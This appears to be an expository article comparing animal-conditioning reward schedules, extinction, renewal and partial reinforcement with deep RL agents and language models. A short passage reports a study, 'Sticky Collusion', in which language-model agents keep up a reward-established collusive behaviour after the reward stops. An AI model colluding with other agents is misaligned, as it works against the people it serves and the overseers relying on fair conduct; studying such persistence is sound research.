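# Reward-schedule experiments from animal conditioning, run on artificial agents

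## What the experiments change, and where an artificial agent can learn

A reward schedule is the rule that decides when reward follows a cue or a response. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied animal learning by changing that rule and recording what the animal does, for instance whether it keeps pressing a lever once the food stops coming. Researchers can do the same with artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and receive a number as reward. Some of these are deep reinforcement learning agents, neural networks that a training algorithm adjusts so that their actions earn more reward. Others are language models and similar networks that have finished training and learn a new task from the record of events in their input.

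*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats animal psychology, game-playing programs and optimal control as three roughly equal sources of reinforcement learning. Some resemblance between a rat and an agent is therefore to be expected, because the agent's learning rule comes partly from theories about animals. A resemblance that nobody built in would be more interesting but harder to establish.

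AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, came to the subject through shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022. Its proponents conjectured that the values an agent ends up with are systematically related to its reinforcement schedule, a term they used broadly to mean which situations reinforcement goes with, and they called for tests on existing agents. Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that the high heritability of many human values contradicts the theory's core claims. His objection concerns people, so it leaves the conjecture about artificial agents to be tested by experiment.

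### One rat in one chamber

An operant chamber is a small box with a lever, a light and a tray into which a dispenser drops food pellets. A hungry rat in the chamber sees the light come on, presses the lever and gets a pellet. The light is the cue, the press is the response and the pellet is the reward. One run through this sequence is a trial, and the trials in one visit to the chamber make up a session. Baum (2025) notes in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules* that researchers usually ignore how the animal worked the lever. They count each operation of the switch as a response and divide the count by the time to get a response rate.

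An experimenter can also arrange for the pellet to follow the light whatever the rat does. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. When the pellet depends on the press, they call it instrumental or operant conditioning.

Continuous reinforcement rewards every trial, while partial reinforcement rewards only some, such as a random half. Once reward stops, animals trained with partial reinforcement tend to keep responding for longer than those trained with continuous reinforcement.

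When the rat can press the lever as often as it likes, partial reinforcement needs a more precise description. A ratio schedule bases rewards on the number of presses. On a fixed-ratio 20 schedule, every twentieth press is rewarded. On a variable-ratio 20 schedule, the required number varies unpredictably around an average of 20. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, a study of mice, a random-ratio schedule with an average of 10 presses could require anywhere from 0 to 44. An interval schedule depends on elapsed time instead. On a fixed-interval 30-second schedule, the first press after 30 seconds is rewarded and earlier presses do nothing. On a variable-interval schedule, the wait varies unpredictably.

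Baum writes the two kinds as functions from the response rate B to the reward rate R. For a variable-ratio schedule with average requirement n,

R = B / n

and for a variable-interval schedule with average interval t,

R = 1 / (t + a/B),

where a equals 1 if the responses fall roughly at random in time and exceeds 1 if they come in bouts. Some numbers help here. At 40 presses a minute, a variable-ratio 20 schedule pays 2 pellets a minute and a variable-interval 30-second schedule pays about 1.9. If the rat doubles its effort to 80 presses a minute, the ratio schedule pays 4 and the interval schedule still pays under 2.

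Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when the experimenter matches the reward rates. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) examined why in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*. An old explanation is that interval schedules reward pausing, since the longer a rat waits, the more likely its next press is to be rewarded. Pérez and colleagues gave some rats an interval schedule that removes this advantage, and by the end of the first phase those rats pressed about as fast as the rats on the ratio schedule, which fits the old explanation. Baum rejects that explanation, arguing that it predicts far lower rates on interval schedules than animals show and doesn't account for the very high rates on ratio schedules. Researchers therefore don't agree on what causes even the most basic schedule effect in animals, which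 matters when matching it to a cause in a network.

### Four learning rules

Let V be the learner's prediction of reward when the light comes on, and let r be what it gets on this trial, 1 for a pellet and 0 for none. The delta rule is

V ← V + α(r − V).

The bracket is the prediction error, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects on each trial. With α = 0.2 and a pellet on every trial, V climbs from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49, and reaches roughly 0.89 after ten trials. With a pellet on a random half of trials, V eventually fluctuates around 0.5. If the pellets stop, V falls by a fifth of its current value on each trial.

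The rule keeps only one number per cue, V, a running average of reward that gives recent trials the most weight. It doesn't record how many trials there were or whether the rewards came steadily. Half a pellet on every trial and a whole pellet on half the trials lead to the same average, although V is noisier in the second case.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the form that psychologists use for several cues in 1972. Each cue i that is present on a trial changes by

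ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(r − ΣV),

where ΣV adds up the predictions of all the cues present, αᵢ reflects how noticeable the cue is and β depends on the reward. (The single learning rate of the delta rule corresponds to the product αβ, and *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) makes the same identification for a type of transformer network.) The sum is what matters. Suppose a light and a tone always appear together, both new, each with a learning rate of 0.2. After one rewarded trial each stands at 0.2, so the joint prediction is already 0.4 and the next error is only 0.6. The two cues end at 0.5 each, where either one alone would have gone to 1. The rule still stores one number per cue, but cues now compete for a limited amount of prediction.

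Neither version has any time inside the trial. Temporal-difference learning adds it. The world passes through states, and the error at each step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* the translation from the laboratory is direct: the conditioned cue is a state, and the learned expectation of food is its value. Say the light comes on three steps before the pellet and γ is 0.9. The state just before the pellet acquires a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the onset of the light 0.81. Value travels backwards from the food to its earliest reliable sign. The store is now one value per state, or, in a deep network, a set of weights that computes a value from whatever the agent sees, so that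 states which look alike share what the agent learns about either.

The policy-gradient update skips prediction and changes behaviour directly. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and θ for the weights of the network that produces this probability. After an action and the total reward G that followed it,

θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. The action becomes more likely if it earned more reward than b and less likely if it earned less. The updated weights encode tendencies to act, but they need not encode any expectation of food unless the designer supplies b from a separate value estimate.

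The choice of baseline can determine the result of a conditioning experiment, so knowing that an agent was "trained by reward" is not enough to predict it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with a variant called GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same task (16 in this paper) and uses their average reward as b. If reward then stops completely, every attempt earns 0 and the average is 0, so G − b is 0 and the update neither strengthens nor weakens the old response. If the baseline still reflected earlier rewards, G − b would be negative and the response would weaken. This is a deduction from the formula, which the paper did not test.

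### Weights and context

All four rules describe changes to stored numbers, which in a deep reinforcement learning agent are ultimately the network's weights. A network can also carry information without changing its weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) explains that a network whose connections include loops can preserve information about past events in its activations. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gets this information from its context, rereading the history of events at each decision.

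Run and Ding (2026) define the boundary precisely in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. The agent picks its action from π(a | o, C), where o is the current observation and C is the context, and its weights θ don't change with each new experience. The context must also contain evidence that the agent can use to improve its later decisions on the task, which rules out ordinary prompting.

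*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration. Its agent chose between two levers (a two-armed bandit), each with its own hidden probability of reward. The probabilities stayed fixed for an episode of 100 trials, and then the agent got a new pair of levers. On each trial, the recurrent network received its last action, the last reward and the trial number, and a conventional algorithm trained its weights over 20,000 episodes. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. The frozen network still found the better lever within each episode, and it lost less reward along the way than two standard hand-written bandit algorithms. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

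That last result shows that reward has two separate roles in such an agent. The training algorithm uses it to compute weight changes, and the network also receives it as an input, like the light. A researcher working with rats controls both through the pellet dispenser, but an experimenter with an artificial agent can remove one and keep the other.

The learning rule is also less certain for a frozen network than for one whose weights change. The code specifies how weights are updated, but a frozen network's rule is a hypothesis about what the network computes as it processes its context. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) examines this question for networks that estimate the value of a state from a context of past transitions. It treats any update inside the network as emerging from pretraining rather than as a copy of a rule that the designers showed it.

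In the simplest manipulation, the experimenter sets the reward to zero after two agents have learned to press a simulated lever when a light comes on.

The first agent's only input is the light, so its input doesn't change when a pellet is missing. Everything it has learned about the lever is in its weights. It keeps pressing indefinitely if the weights are frozen, but if training continues, pressing can fade over many trials, at a pace that depends on the learning rate and the baseline. The change is still there the next day.

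The other agent is a frozen network like that of Wang and colleagues, or a language model with its trial history in the prompt. It receives the zero reward as an input and may stop pressing within a few trials without any change in its weights. Whether it does depends on its training. A network trained only on levers whose odds stay fixed for a whole episode has had no training in rewards that stop. The rewarded trials also remain in its context, where they count as evidence for pressing until the network discounts them or they drop out of the window. Run and Ding describe such context as stale. If the experimenter clears the context, the agent loses what it learned there about both pressing and stopping.

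In a prompt, writing "reward: 0" after each press shows the model that the press failed. Deleting the reward line leaves the model with no information about the outcome, so it tests something different, even though both changes may look like stopping the reward.

Language-model agents can learn in their context and their weights at once. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran one nine-billion-parameter model through 109 tasks in four environments, such as one code repository or one database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without any adaptation, the model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts. Keeping past attempts in the context, with frozen weights, raised this to 49.4%, and adding GRPO weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Each stream held only 21 to 44 tasks, which favours learning in context because it is faster, so these results are weak evidence about long training. With past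 attempts in context, the agents looked fewer things up but often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The weight updates partly restored those steps. An experimenter who stopped rewarding such an agent would have to freeze either the context or the weights to find out which produced the change in behaviour.

### From the chamber to the simulator and the prompt

The laboratory vocabulary needs a translation for agents, and part of it has no equivalent.

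| Rat in a chamber | Agent in an episodic simulator | Language model with a text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: cue, response, outcome | A stretch of steps inside an episode, or a whole episode | One block of text with cue, choice and outcome |
| Session: one visit to the chamber | An episode, or all episodes between two resets of the agent's state | One unbroken context |
| Elapsed time: seconds | Simulator steps | None, unless the text supplies it |
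| Hunger: food restriction | None, unless the designer programs it | None |
| Response rate: presses per minute | Share of steps with a press | Share of turns with a press, or the probability the model gives to pressing |

The word "trial" means different things in different papers. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a trial is a whole series of episodes in the same environment. The recurrent state carries over between episodes and resets only between trials, so a trial is much closer to a rat's session. Wang and colleagues, working on the same idea in the same year, reset the state at every episode and fitted up to 150 trials into one episode.

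*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early platform for running laboratory protocols on agents. It is a testing room inside DeepMind Lab, a 3D game world for training agents. The agent stands in front of a large simulated monitor, starts a trial by looking at a red cross in the centre, and responds by turning its gaze to a target. An episode can hold any number of trials. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct trial and 0 for everything else. The researchers had also tried schedules with penalties for errors and small rewards for intermediate steps, but these made learning slower and less stable.

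Leibo and colleagues argued that such an agent should be compared with a monkey rather than a human volunteer, who hears the instructions and finishes in about an hour. A monkey has to discover the task through reward, as the agents of 2018 did. This can take the monkey many months, long enough for slow processes such as habit formation to affect the result, and deep reinforcement learning is similarly slow. Part of the argument no longer holds for language models, because they can read instructions. An experimenter who wants the animal version has to withhold them, as Bugaud (2026) did in *CheeseBench* with an operant chamber drawn in text characters. But overtraining is still a concern for anything an agent learns in its weights, so a quick human experiment is a poor match for a million training steps.

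Time is the hardest part of these experiments to transfer to artificial agents. Psychlab measures reaction times in game steps. A human player's figures would change if the engine ran at 30 steps a second instead of 60, so Psychlab allows only qualitative comparisons. Ratio schedules transfer well because they count responses. A 30-second interval schedule is undefined until the experimenter decides how many steps make a second, and in a prompt it can at best count turns. Pauses between trials are also hard to reproduce. A rat spends the pause in the chamber, but for many agents the next trial starts immediately unless the experimenter adds empty steps.

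Simulators can also add a reward schedule that the experimenter didn't choose. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later virtual laboratory with buttons and reward dispensers, and lists DeepMind Lab among the environments that were no longer actively maintained. In the Animal-AI arena, each episode has a step limit, and the agent's score drops by one divided by that limit at every step. This penalty encourages the agent to act quickly, which is useful for most purposes, but in a conditioning experiment it means that waiting lowers the agent's score. Setting the limit to zero removes the penalty.

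A standard artificial agent has no equivalent of hunger. In the mouse study of food restriction, unrestricted mice on an interval schedule made 2.8 presses per reward and later 3.4, while strongly restricted mice made 5.2 and later 9.3. The experimenters used these figures to set the ratio requirements for similar mice in other groups. For a standard agent, a reward of 1 enters the update as 1 on both the first delivery and the ten-thousandth, so the agent never becomes sated during a session, and the experimenter can't make it more motivated by withholding food beforehand.

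An advantage of artificial agents is that an experimenter can train one, copy it exactly and put each copy on a different schedule. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), for example, two copies of one language model received the same rewards, but only one copy's answers influenced those rewards.

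## Extinction: what happens when reward stops or moves

The simplest change to a reward schedule is to stop the reward. If a rat has learned to press when a light comes on and the experimenter then empties the pellet dispenser, the rat gradually presses less over the following trials. Psychologists call both the procedure and the decline extinction. The decline is slower if only some of the training trials ended in a pellet, which is known as the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

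But the response tends to come back. If the rat spends some time away from the task, it presses again when it next sees the light, which is called spontaneous recovery. An unsignalled free pellet can also bring the pressing back, and so can a change of surroundings. In an ABA experiment, the rat learns to press in context A, perhaps a room with its own smell and lighting, and goes through extinction in context B. When it returns to A, it presses again, even though there is still no food. This is called renewal.

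Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, take renewal to show that extinction doesn't delete the original association, although it may weaken it. The rat got no pellets between its last extinction trial and the test, so it had no chance to relearn. If extinction had erased what the rat knew about the light and the food, returning to the old room could not have revived its response. Extinction must therefore have added something, presumably a memory that the light no longer leads to food, which applies mainly where and when the rat acquired it. Relearning also suggests that the original association survives. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) notes that animals commonly learn a pairing faster after extinction than they did at first.

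### What the value-learning rules do

Under the delta rule, a trial without reward subtracts a fixed fraction α of the current prediction. After n such trials,

Vₙ = V₀(1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 1, the prediction is 0.8 after one trial, 0.41 after four and 0.11 after ten. This resembles the animal's gradual decline. But V is all that the rule stores about the light, so once V is close to 0, the learner is in practically the same state as one that never got a pellet. Extinction has erased what it learned, so the prediction doesn't recover after a delay, and relearning takes about as long as learning did.

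Temporal-difference learning also erases learned values, but with a lag. Suppose again that the light comes on three steps before the pellet, and that the three states have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. On the first trial without a pellet, only the last state has a prediction error, and its value falls to 0.8. The middle state's value starts to fall on the second trial. The value at the onset of the light stays at 0.81 for two trials and falls to 0.80 on the third. A short plateau before responding declines is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a second memory.

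A learner that processes events over time also needs a way to detect that an expected reward did not come. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* has to set this by hand for its recurrent network, which computes its surprise at a missing reward five seconds after the reward would normally come. With this rule, the learned association disappears rapidly.

The same algebra applies to some networks that learn from their context with frozen weights. *Attention as Conditioning* works it out for linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in transformers. If the network writes to its memory by the delta rule, unrewarded trials shrink the response geometrically, but only for the cue shown on those trials. If it adds up pairings without an error term, an unrewarded trial adds nothing, so the response never extinguishes. If its memory decays, the response fades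 whichever cue appears. A response that has gone cannot recover in any of the three cases, provided later cues don't overlap with the old one. The proof covers only a single memory state, but trained networks with several layers also showed no spontaneous recovery in the paper's tests. Ordinary softmax attention doesn't exactly match any of the learning rules, so the algebra alone doesn't extend these results to standard language models.

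Renewal is a less clear-cut case than recovery after a delay. Walther and colleagues say the original Rescorla–Wagner model can't account for it because the model treats extinction as unlearning. That is right if the light is the only cue, but the model adds up the predictions of every cue present, and a room can be a cue. Suppose the light and room A are equally noticeable and end training at 0.5 each. In room B, which starts at 0, the combined prediction is 0.5. Extinction brings this sum to 0 by lowering both cues equally, so the light ends at 0.25 and room B at −0.25. Back in room A, the prediction rises to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

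The rule therefore predicts strong renewal without a second memory of the light. Room B took half the loss during extinction, and room A lost nothing because it was absent. This derivation relies on convenient assumptions, but it means that renewal in an artificial agent is weak evidence that its extinction resembles an animal's. Spontaneous recovery is harder to produce with this rule, because the formula doesn't include the passage of time.

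### Why a policy-gradient agent may keep pressing

A policy-gradient learner has no reason to extinguish in the same way, because its updates depend on how the actions compare with one another. Suppose that every action now earns the same reward R. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, its update is

α Σₐ π(a | s)(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s) = α(R − b) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0.

The first step holds because π times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of π. The last step follows because the probabilities always add to 1, and a constant has zero gradient. R can be 0 or 10, and b can be any baseline that doesn't depend on the action.

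When reward stops, a baseline left over from rewarded trials does not, on average, push the agent away from pressing. Unrewarded presses count as worse than usual, but so does holding back, which also goes unrewarded. Take an agent that presses 90% of the time and still has a baseline of 1. Each press lowers its tendency to press, measured in log-odds, by 0.1α, and each trial on which it holds back raises that tendency by 0.9α. Since it holds back on one trial in ten, the changes cancel on average, though a single run will wander.

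If the baseline comes from a separate value estimate, the delta rule can bring that estimate down to 0, and then the wandering stops too. The agent now predicts no food but keeps pressing. Under GRPO, every update is zero, not just the average.

These results are derived algebraically, not measured, and they assume the agent makes one decision at a time, with actions drawn from the current policy. An agent that evaluates its actions with multi-step value estimates can drift for a while as those estimates fall.

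Something else has to break the tie before pressing declines. A response cost does it. If each press costs c and p is the probability of pressing, the log-odds of pressing change on average by

−α p(1 − p)c

per trial. At p = 0.99 the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.25, some 25 times larger. A thoroughly trained response would start to fade very slowly and then speed up, whereas the delta rule takes its biggest step on the first unrewarded trial. Anyone with a simulator could check which curve an agent follows. A rival reward of c for holding back has the same effect as a cost of c for pressing. An entropy bonus, an extra term that many training algorithms use to keep an agent's choices varied, pushes the agent towards pressing half the time and no lower.

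In animal extinction experiments, pressing and not pressing are never tied in value, because pressing takes effort and the rat has other things to do in the chamber. An experimenter who sees an artificial agent press indefinitely should first check whether the agent loses anything by pressing.

### Renewal in a maze agent

Walther and colleagues put a deep reinforcement learning agent through the whole ABA procedure. They based their study on an experiment by André and Manahan-Vaughan, in which rats ran through a T-shaped maze for food at the end of one arm. Once the rats had learned this, the experimenters changed the smells and visual cues and stopped rewarding that arm. When the rats were choosing between the arms at random, the experimenters restored the original smells and visual cues, and control animals went to the formerly rewarded arm more often than to the other.

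The artificial version was a small simulated robot with a panoramic camera in a virtual T-maze. It received a strip of 30 colour pixels and chose where to move next. Red lighting marked context A and white lighting marked context B, but the agent received no explicit signal that contexts existed or that one had changed. It learned with a deep Q-network, which uses temporal-difference errors to estimate a value for each action in each state. The agent picked the action with the highest value 70% of the time and moved at random otherwise. It stored each step in a replay memory, and the network was trained on random batches of these steps. The standard memory held the most recent 5,000 steps.

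The agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 1 point for reaching the end of either arm. During acquisition, it gained another 10 points at the end of the left arm. In extinction and the final test, the left arm's reward dropped to 1 point, the same as the right arm's. Each of the three phases lasted 300 trials.

The agents soon turned left almost every time. For the first 50 or so extinction trials they kept doing so despite the new lighting and the missing points, and then their preference gradually faded. When the red lights came back, they abruptly started turning left again, and stopped only after further trials without the extra reward. Walther and colleagues attribute the early plateau to generalisation from context A to context B. The choice rule may also contribute, because an agent that picks the higher-valued option will keep turning left even when left's value is only slightly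 higher.

For comparison, the researchers ran an older model by Redish and colleagues, which receives its contexts as explicit labels. In some runs, that model never extinguished. In the rest, it changed its behaviour on the first unrewarded trial, which animals do not do.

To imitate damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that animals need for renewal, Walther and colleagues cut the agents' replay memory from 5,000 steps to 150. The impaired agents learned the maze as well as the intact ones, but they extinguished faster and showed no renewal. The renewal score is the number of left turns early in the test divided by the number late in extinction, minus 1, so a positive score means that the old response returned. The intact agents scored about 0.59 and the impaired agents about −0.14. In the rat experiment, the control animals scored about 1.08, and rats given a drug that interferes with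 plasticity in the hippocampus scored about 0.45, so the drugged rats still showed some renewal. Renewal was lower in both the impaired agents and the drugged rats, but the sizes of the reductions don't match closely, and there is no particular reason why removing 97% of the replay memory should have the same effect as a dose of the drug.

A second maze gave the same pattern with punishment. The agent had to reach a goal without crossing a shock zone, which deducted 20 points. Memory-intact agents learned to go around the zone on about 80% of trials. In context B, where the shocks were off, they gradually learned to cut through it, but they started avoiding it again when they returned to context A. The impaired agents again extinguished faster and showed no renewal.

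The contents of the replay memory explain this difference. During extinction, an intact agent trains on a mixture of old steps in red light, where turning left earned 11 points, and new steps in white light, where it earned 1. The network can fit both only if it treats the two contexts differently. Walther and colleagues observed this change in the network's upper layers, which represented red and white scenes almost alike at the end of acquisition. By the end of extinction the two sets of scenes formed well-separated clusters, and the clusters moved back together during the test phase, when neither context gave extra reward. An impaired agent's memory soon holds only extinction steps, so its representations of the contexts never separate and it overwrites what it learned in context A, a failure that machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

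This also qualifies the sum-of-cues derivation, in which the room alone was enough for renewal. The impaired agents saw the same red and white light as the others, but in their network colour didn't act as a separate cue with its own value, because they had seen only one colour during acquisition.

The intact agent's old response survives extinction because the training algorithm keeps re-teaching it from stored records. An animal's old response also seems to survive. Walther and colleagues propose that the hippocampus contributes to renewal in a similar way, by remembering and replaying episodes rather than by representing the context itself. Their simulation can suggest this prediction about brains but cannot test it. Unlike an animal, the agent would show no spontaneous recovery after being switched off for a week unless replay continued during that time, because its weights and memory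 would not otherwise change. An earlier model by Ludvig and colleagues, which added replay to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, could account for spontaneous recovery, though it too needed explicit signals for its cues and contexts.

Renewal in the shock maze was reliable only when the agents stored more than about 4,000 steps and moved at random on 25% to 35% of steps. Agents that explored much less showed no renewal at any memory size, because they had never extinguished the old response. They kept to the route they had learned, so they seldom encountered evidence that the shocks had stopped. Such an agent looks like one whose learning rule preserves the old response, but it only has to enter the shock zone a few times to unlearn it.

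The outcome in the T-maze also depends on the learning rule. Once both arms give the same reward, a value learner gradually loses its preference for the left arm, because its estimate for that arm falls to match its estimate for the right. By the derivation above, a policy-gradient agent's updates would not, on average, push it away from the left arm, so it could go on preferring that arm indefinitely.

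### Language models when reward stops or moves

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports how often three language models showed a behaviour that reward had established. While the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna showed it in 83% of episodes, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite showed it in 100%. After the reward and the feedback on it stopped without notice, the rate was 78% for GPT-6-Luna and still 100% for the other two. When the agents were told that the reward had stopped, the rates were 56% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 97% for Gemini. None of the models showed the behaviour once their memory was wiped.

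Moving the reward to another response gives the learner a stronger reason to change than pure extinction, which offers no rival reward. Psychologists call it a reversal when two responses swap outcomes. Experimenters can run a reversal by updating the model's weights, as *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* does in one test of its yoked copies, but none of the following experiments changed the weights.

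Some studies found models that adapt very quickly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the participant matches cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out from feedback which attribute counts. After enough correct matches, the rule changes without notice. The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices and found that the language models were typically more sensitive than humans to both "correct" and "incorrect" feedback. The task is famous, though, and the language models may well have been trained on descriptions of it.

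*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by using made-up words such as "baf" and "teq". The model answers "left" or "right" to each of four words, earning $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Every 15 to 32 trials, a hidden context switches and all four correct answers swap sides, over a run of up to 320 trials. A learner that followed the delta rule for each word would have to unlearn the words one at a time, so it would still give the old answer to any word that hadn't come up since the switch. A learner that had inferred the two contexts could change all four answers after one unexpected zero reward. The paper links inference in language models to an abstract geometry in their internal representations. A model that reverses by such inference keeps the old answers and can go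 back to them when the old context returns, which is closer to renewal than to extinction under the delta rule.

Other models adapt to reversals much less reliably. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave it a two-armed bandit and reversed the rewards once, at trial 50. Centaur's choices reversed only weakly, with wide variation between runs, and in some runs they did not reverse at all, even though its training data included a task with several reversals. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested agents in environments whose rules drift and found that difficulty depended on the type of change. In 17.7% of episodes, agents noticed that new factors had started to matter but missed that a known factor now worked in the opposite direction. In 4.1%, they noticed the reversal but missed the new factors.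 The paper's explanation is that getting a reversal right requires knowing the factor's direction both before and after the change, so some of the gap may come from agents never having learned the original direction properly.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested agents in a setting closer to everyday use. Each agent had three groups of tools that did the same scheduling work, but only one group worked reliably at a time. Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then split each run into three copies. In the first, B stayed reliable; in the second, A became reliable again; and in the third, the reliable group was C, which had never worked before. The agents got no warning of these changes, only success or failure messages from the tools. The table gives the share of the agents' calls that went to the reliable group in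 the 25 turns after the split, with 16 runs per model.

| Model | B stays reliable | A becomes reliable again | C becomes reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

All four models did worst when the reward moved somewhere it had never been. MiMo scored 0.82 when the reward returned to A, but only 0.40 in the no-shift control. It seems to have favoured A all along, so the 0.82 isn't good evidence of reversal learning.

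GPT-5.5 has a low score for another reason. It called several groups in the same turn, including the reliable one, and completed 87% of its turns even when only C worked. A turn counted as complete regardless of how many useless calls it included, so the model had nothing to gain in the test by dropping tools that had stopped working. Like the training update discussed earlier, the test's scoring had no response cost.

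Ye also tried a prompt that told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch after a failure. Ye's accuracy measure multiplies the shares from each period after a shift, so it is high only if the agent follows every change. With this prompt, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo and from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini. The persistence of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek was therefore mostly a default that an instruction could override, though the instruction was evidently not enough for MiMo and Gemini.

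A delta rule fitted to a model's choices gives a rough idea of how fast the model would abandon an option that stopped giving rewards, if it really learned that way. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted one such rule, Rescorla–Wagner, to language models' choices between two options and found learning rates from 0.09 to 0.33. Once rewards stopped, the option's learned value would halve in about seven trials at the lowest rate and two at the highest. But the fits also showed that models almost always picked the option with the higher learned value, at least when the two options were equally good. A model like that would keep its old choice until the learned value fell below the alternative's, then switch abruptly. These are predictions about extinction, extrapolated from bandits whose reward probabilities stayed fixed.

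### Repeated answers and unfinished goals

Babies between about 8 and 12 months old who have repeatedly found a toy under box A will keep searching there after watching someone hide it under box B. In an earlier paper, *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) built a text version of this A-not-B error for language models. They showed a model between 3 and 25 multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, then asked one whose answer was B. Each question had two options, and each task had 100 test questions.

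The worst result came from Llama3-8b on mathematics questions. It got 36% right with 25 ordinary examples and 6% with 25 examples that all had the answer A. Llama3-70b, however, fell only from 28% to 24% on the same questions, and the small Qwen1.5-7b improved from 86% to 92%. On science questions, which the models found easy, scores hardly changed. Han and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the pattern when they are unsure of the answer, which fits these differences reasonably well.

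This experiment probably has little to do with extinction. The model was never rewarded for choosing A. It only read a list of questions in which A was correct, so the experiment measures how far a model copies a pattern in its prompt. The models are also old. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists the A-not-B error, but its example is the one Han and colleagues collected from Gemini in 2024, when they warned that later versions might answer differently.

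Tasks with goals provide a better comparison with people, because the participant chooses a goal and works towards it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game in which players fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. A net holds one kind of animal, and each full net earns a point. The number of animals on offer drifts from trial to trial and sometimes jumps, so that another kind becomes the better choice. Switching to another kind empties the net. People are known to stay with their first choice for too long in this game.

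The indifference point measures persistence as how much better off a player must be by switching before it is as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0, and a higher number means more persistence. Humans averaged 3.17. Qwen3 32B (2.67) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.49) were not reliably different from humans, while GPT-5 was more persistent at 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so its indifference point couldn't be calculated.

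Qwen3 32B had an indifference point similar to the humans' but filled only about 34 nets, compared with their 39, possibly because it made poorer choices after switching. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all the measures, but it may have trained on the human data, which were public.

Centaur had failed to reverse reliably in the bandit, but here it made the opposite error and gave up goals too early, with an indifference point of −1.68. It filled only about 20 nets. It also often failed to name any available option, so the researchers had to ask again. Depending on whether a task calls for switching or staying, erratic answers like these can look like persistence or flexibility.

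## Partial against continuous reinforcement

Extinction is slower after partial reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement. Psychologists have studied this partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) since the late 1930s. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, calls the effect ubiquitous and reports it in many species.

The direction of the effect is puzzling. Many theories treat responding as a measure of how strongly the animal associates the cue with food. On this view, unrewarded trials should weaken that association or build up an opposing one, so partial reinforcement should leave a weaker response that disappears sooner.

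### The delta rule gets the order backwards

A delta-rule learner with a learning rate α of 0.1 that responds as long as its prediction V is at least 0.1 shows the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). After continuous reinforcement, V is 1. Each omitted reward reduces V by 10%, so V drops below the threshold at the 22nd omission. After training with reward on a random half of trials, V is about 0.5, and 16 omissions are enough. The partially trained learner therefore stops responding first.

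Random variation in V rarely changes this result. After partial training, V fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the learner typically stops between the 13th and 18th omission. To last for 22 omissions, it would have to enter extinction with V above 0.91.

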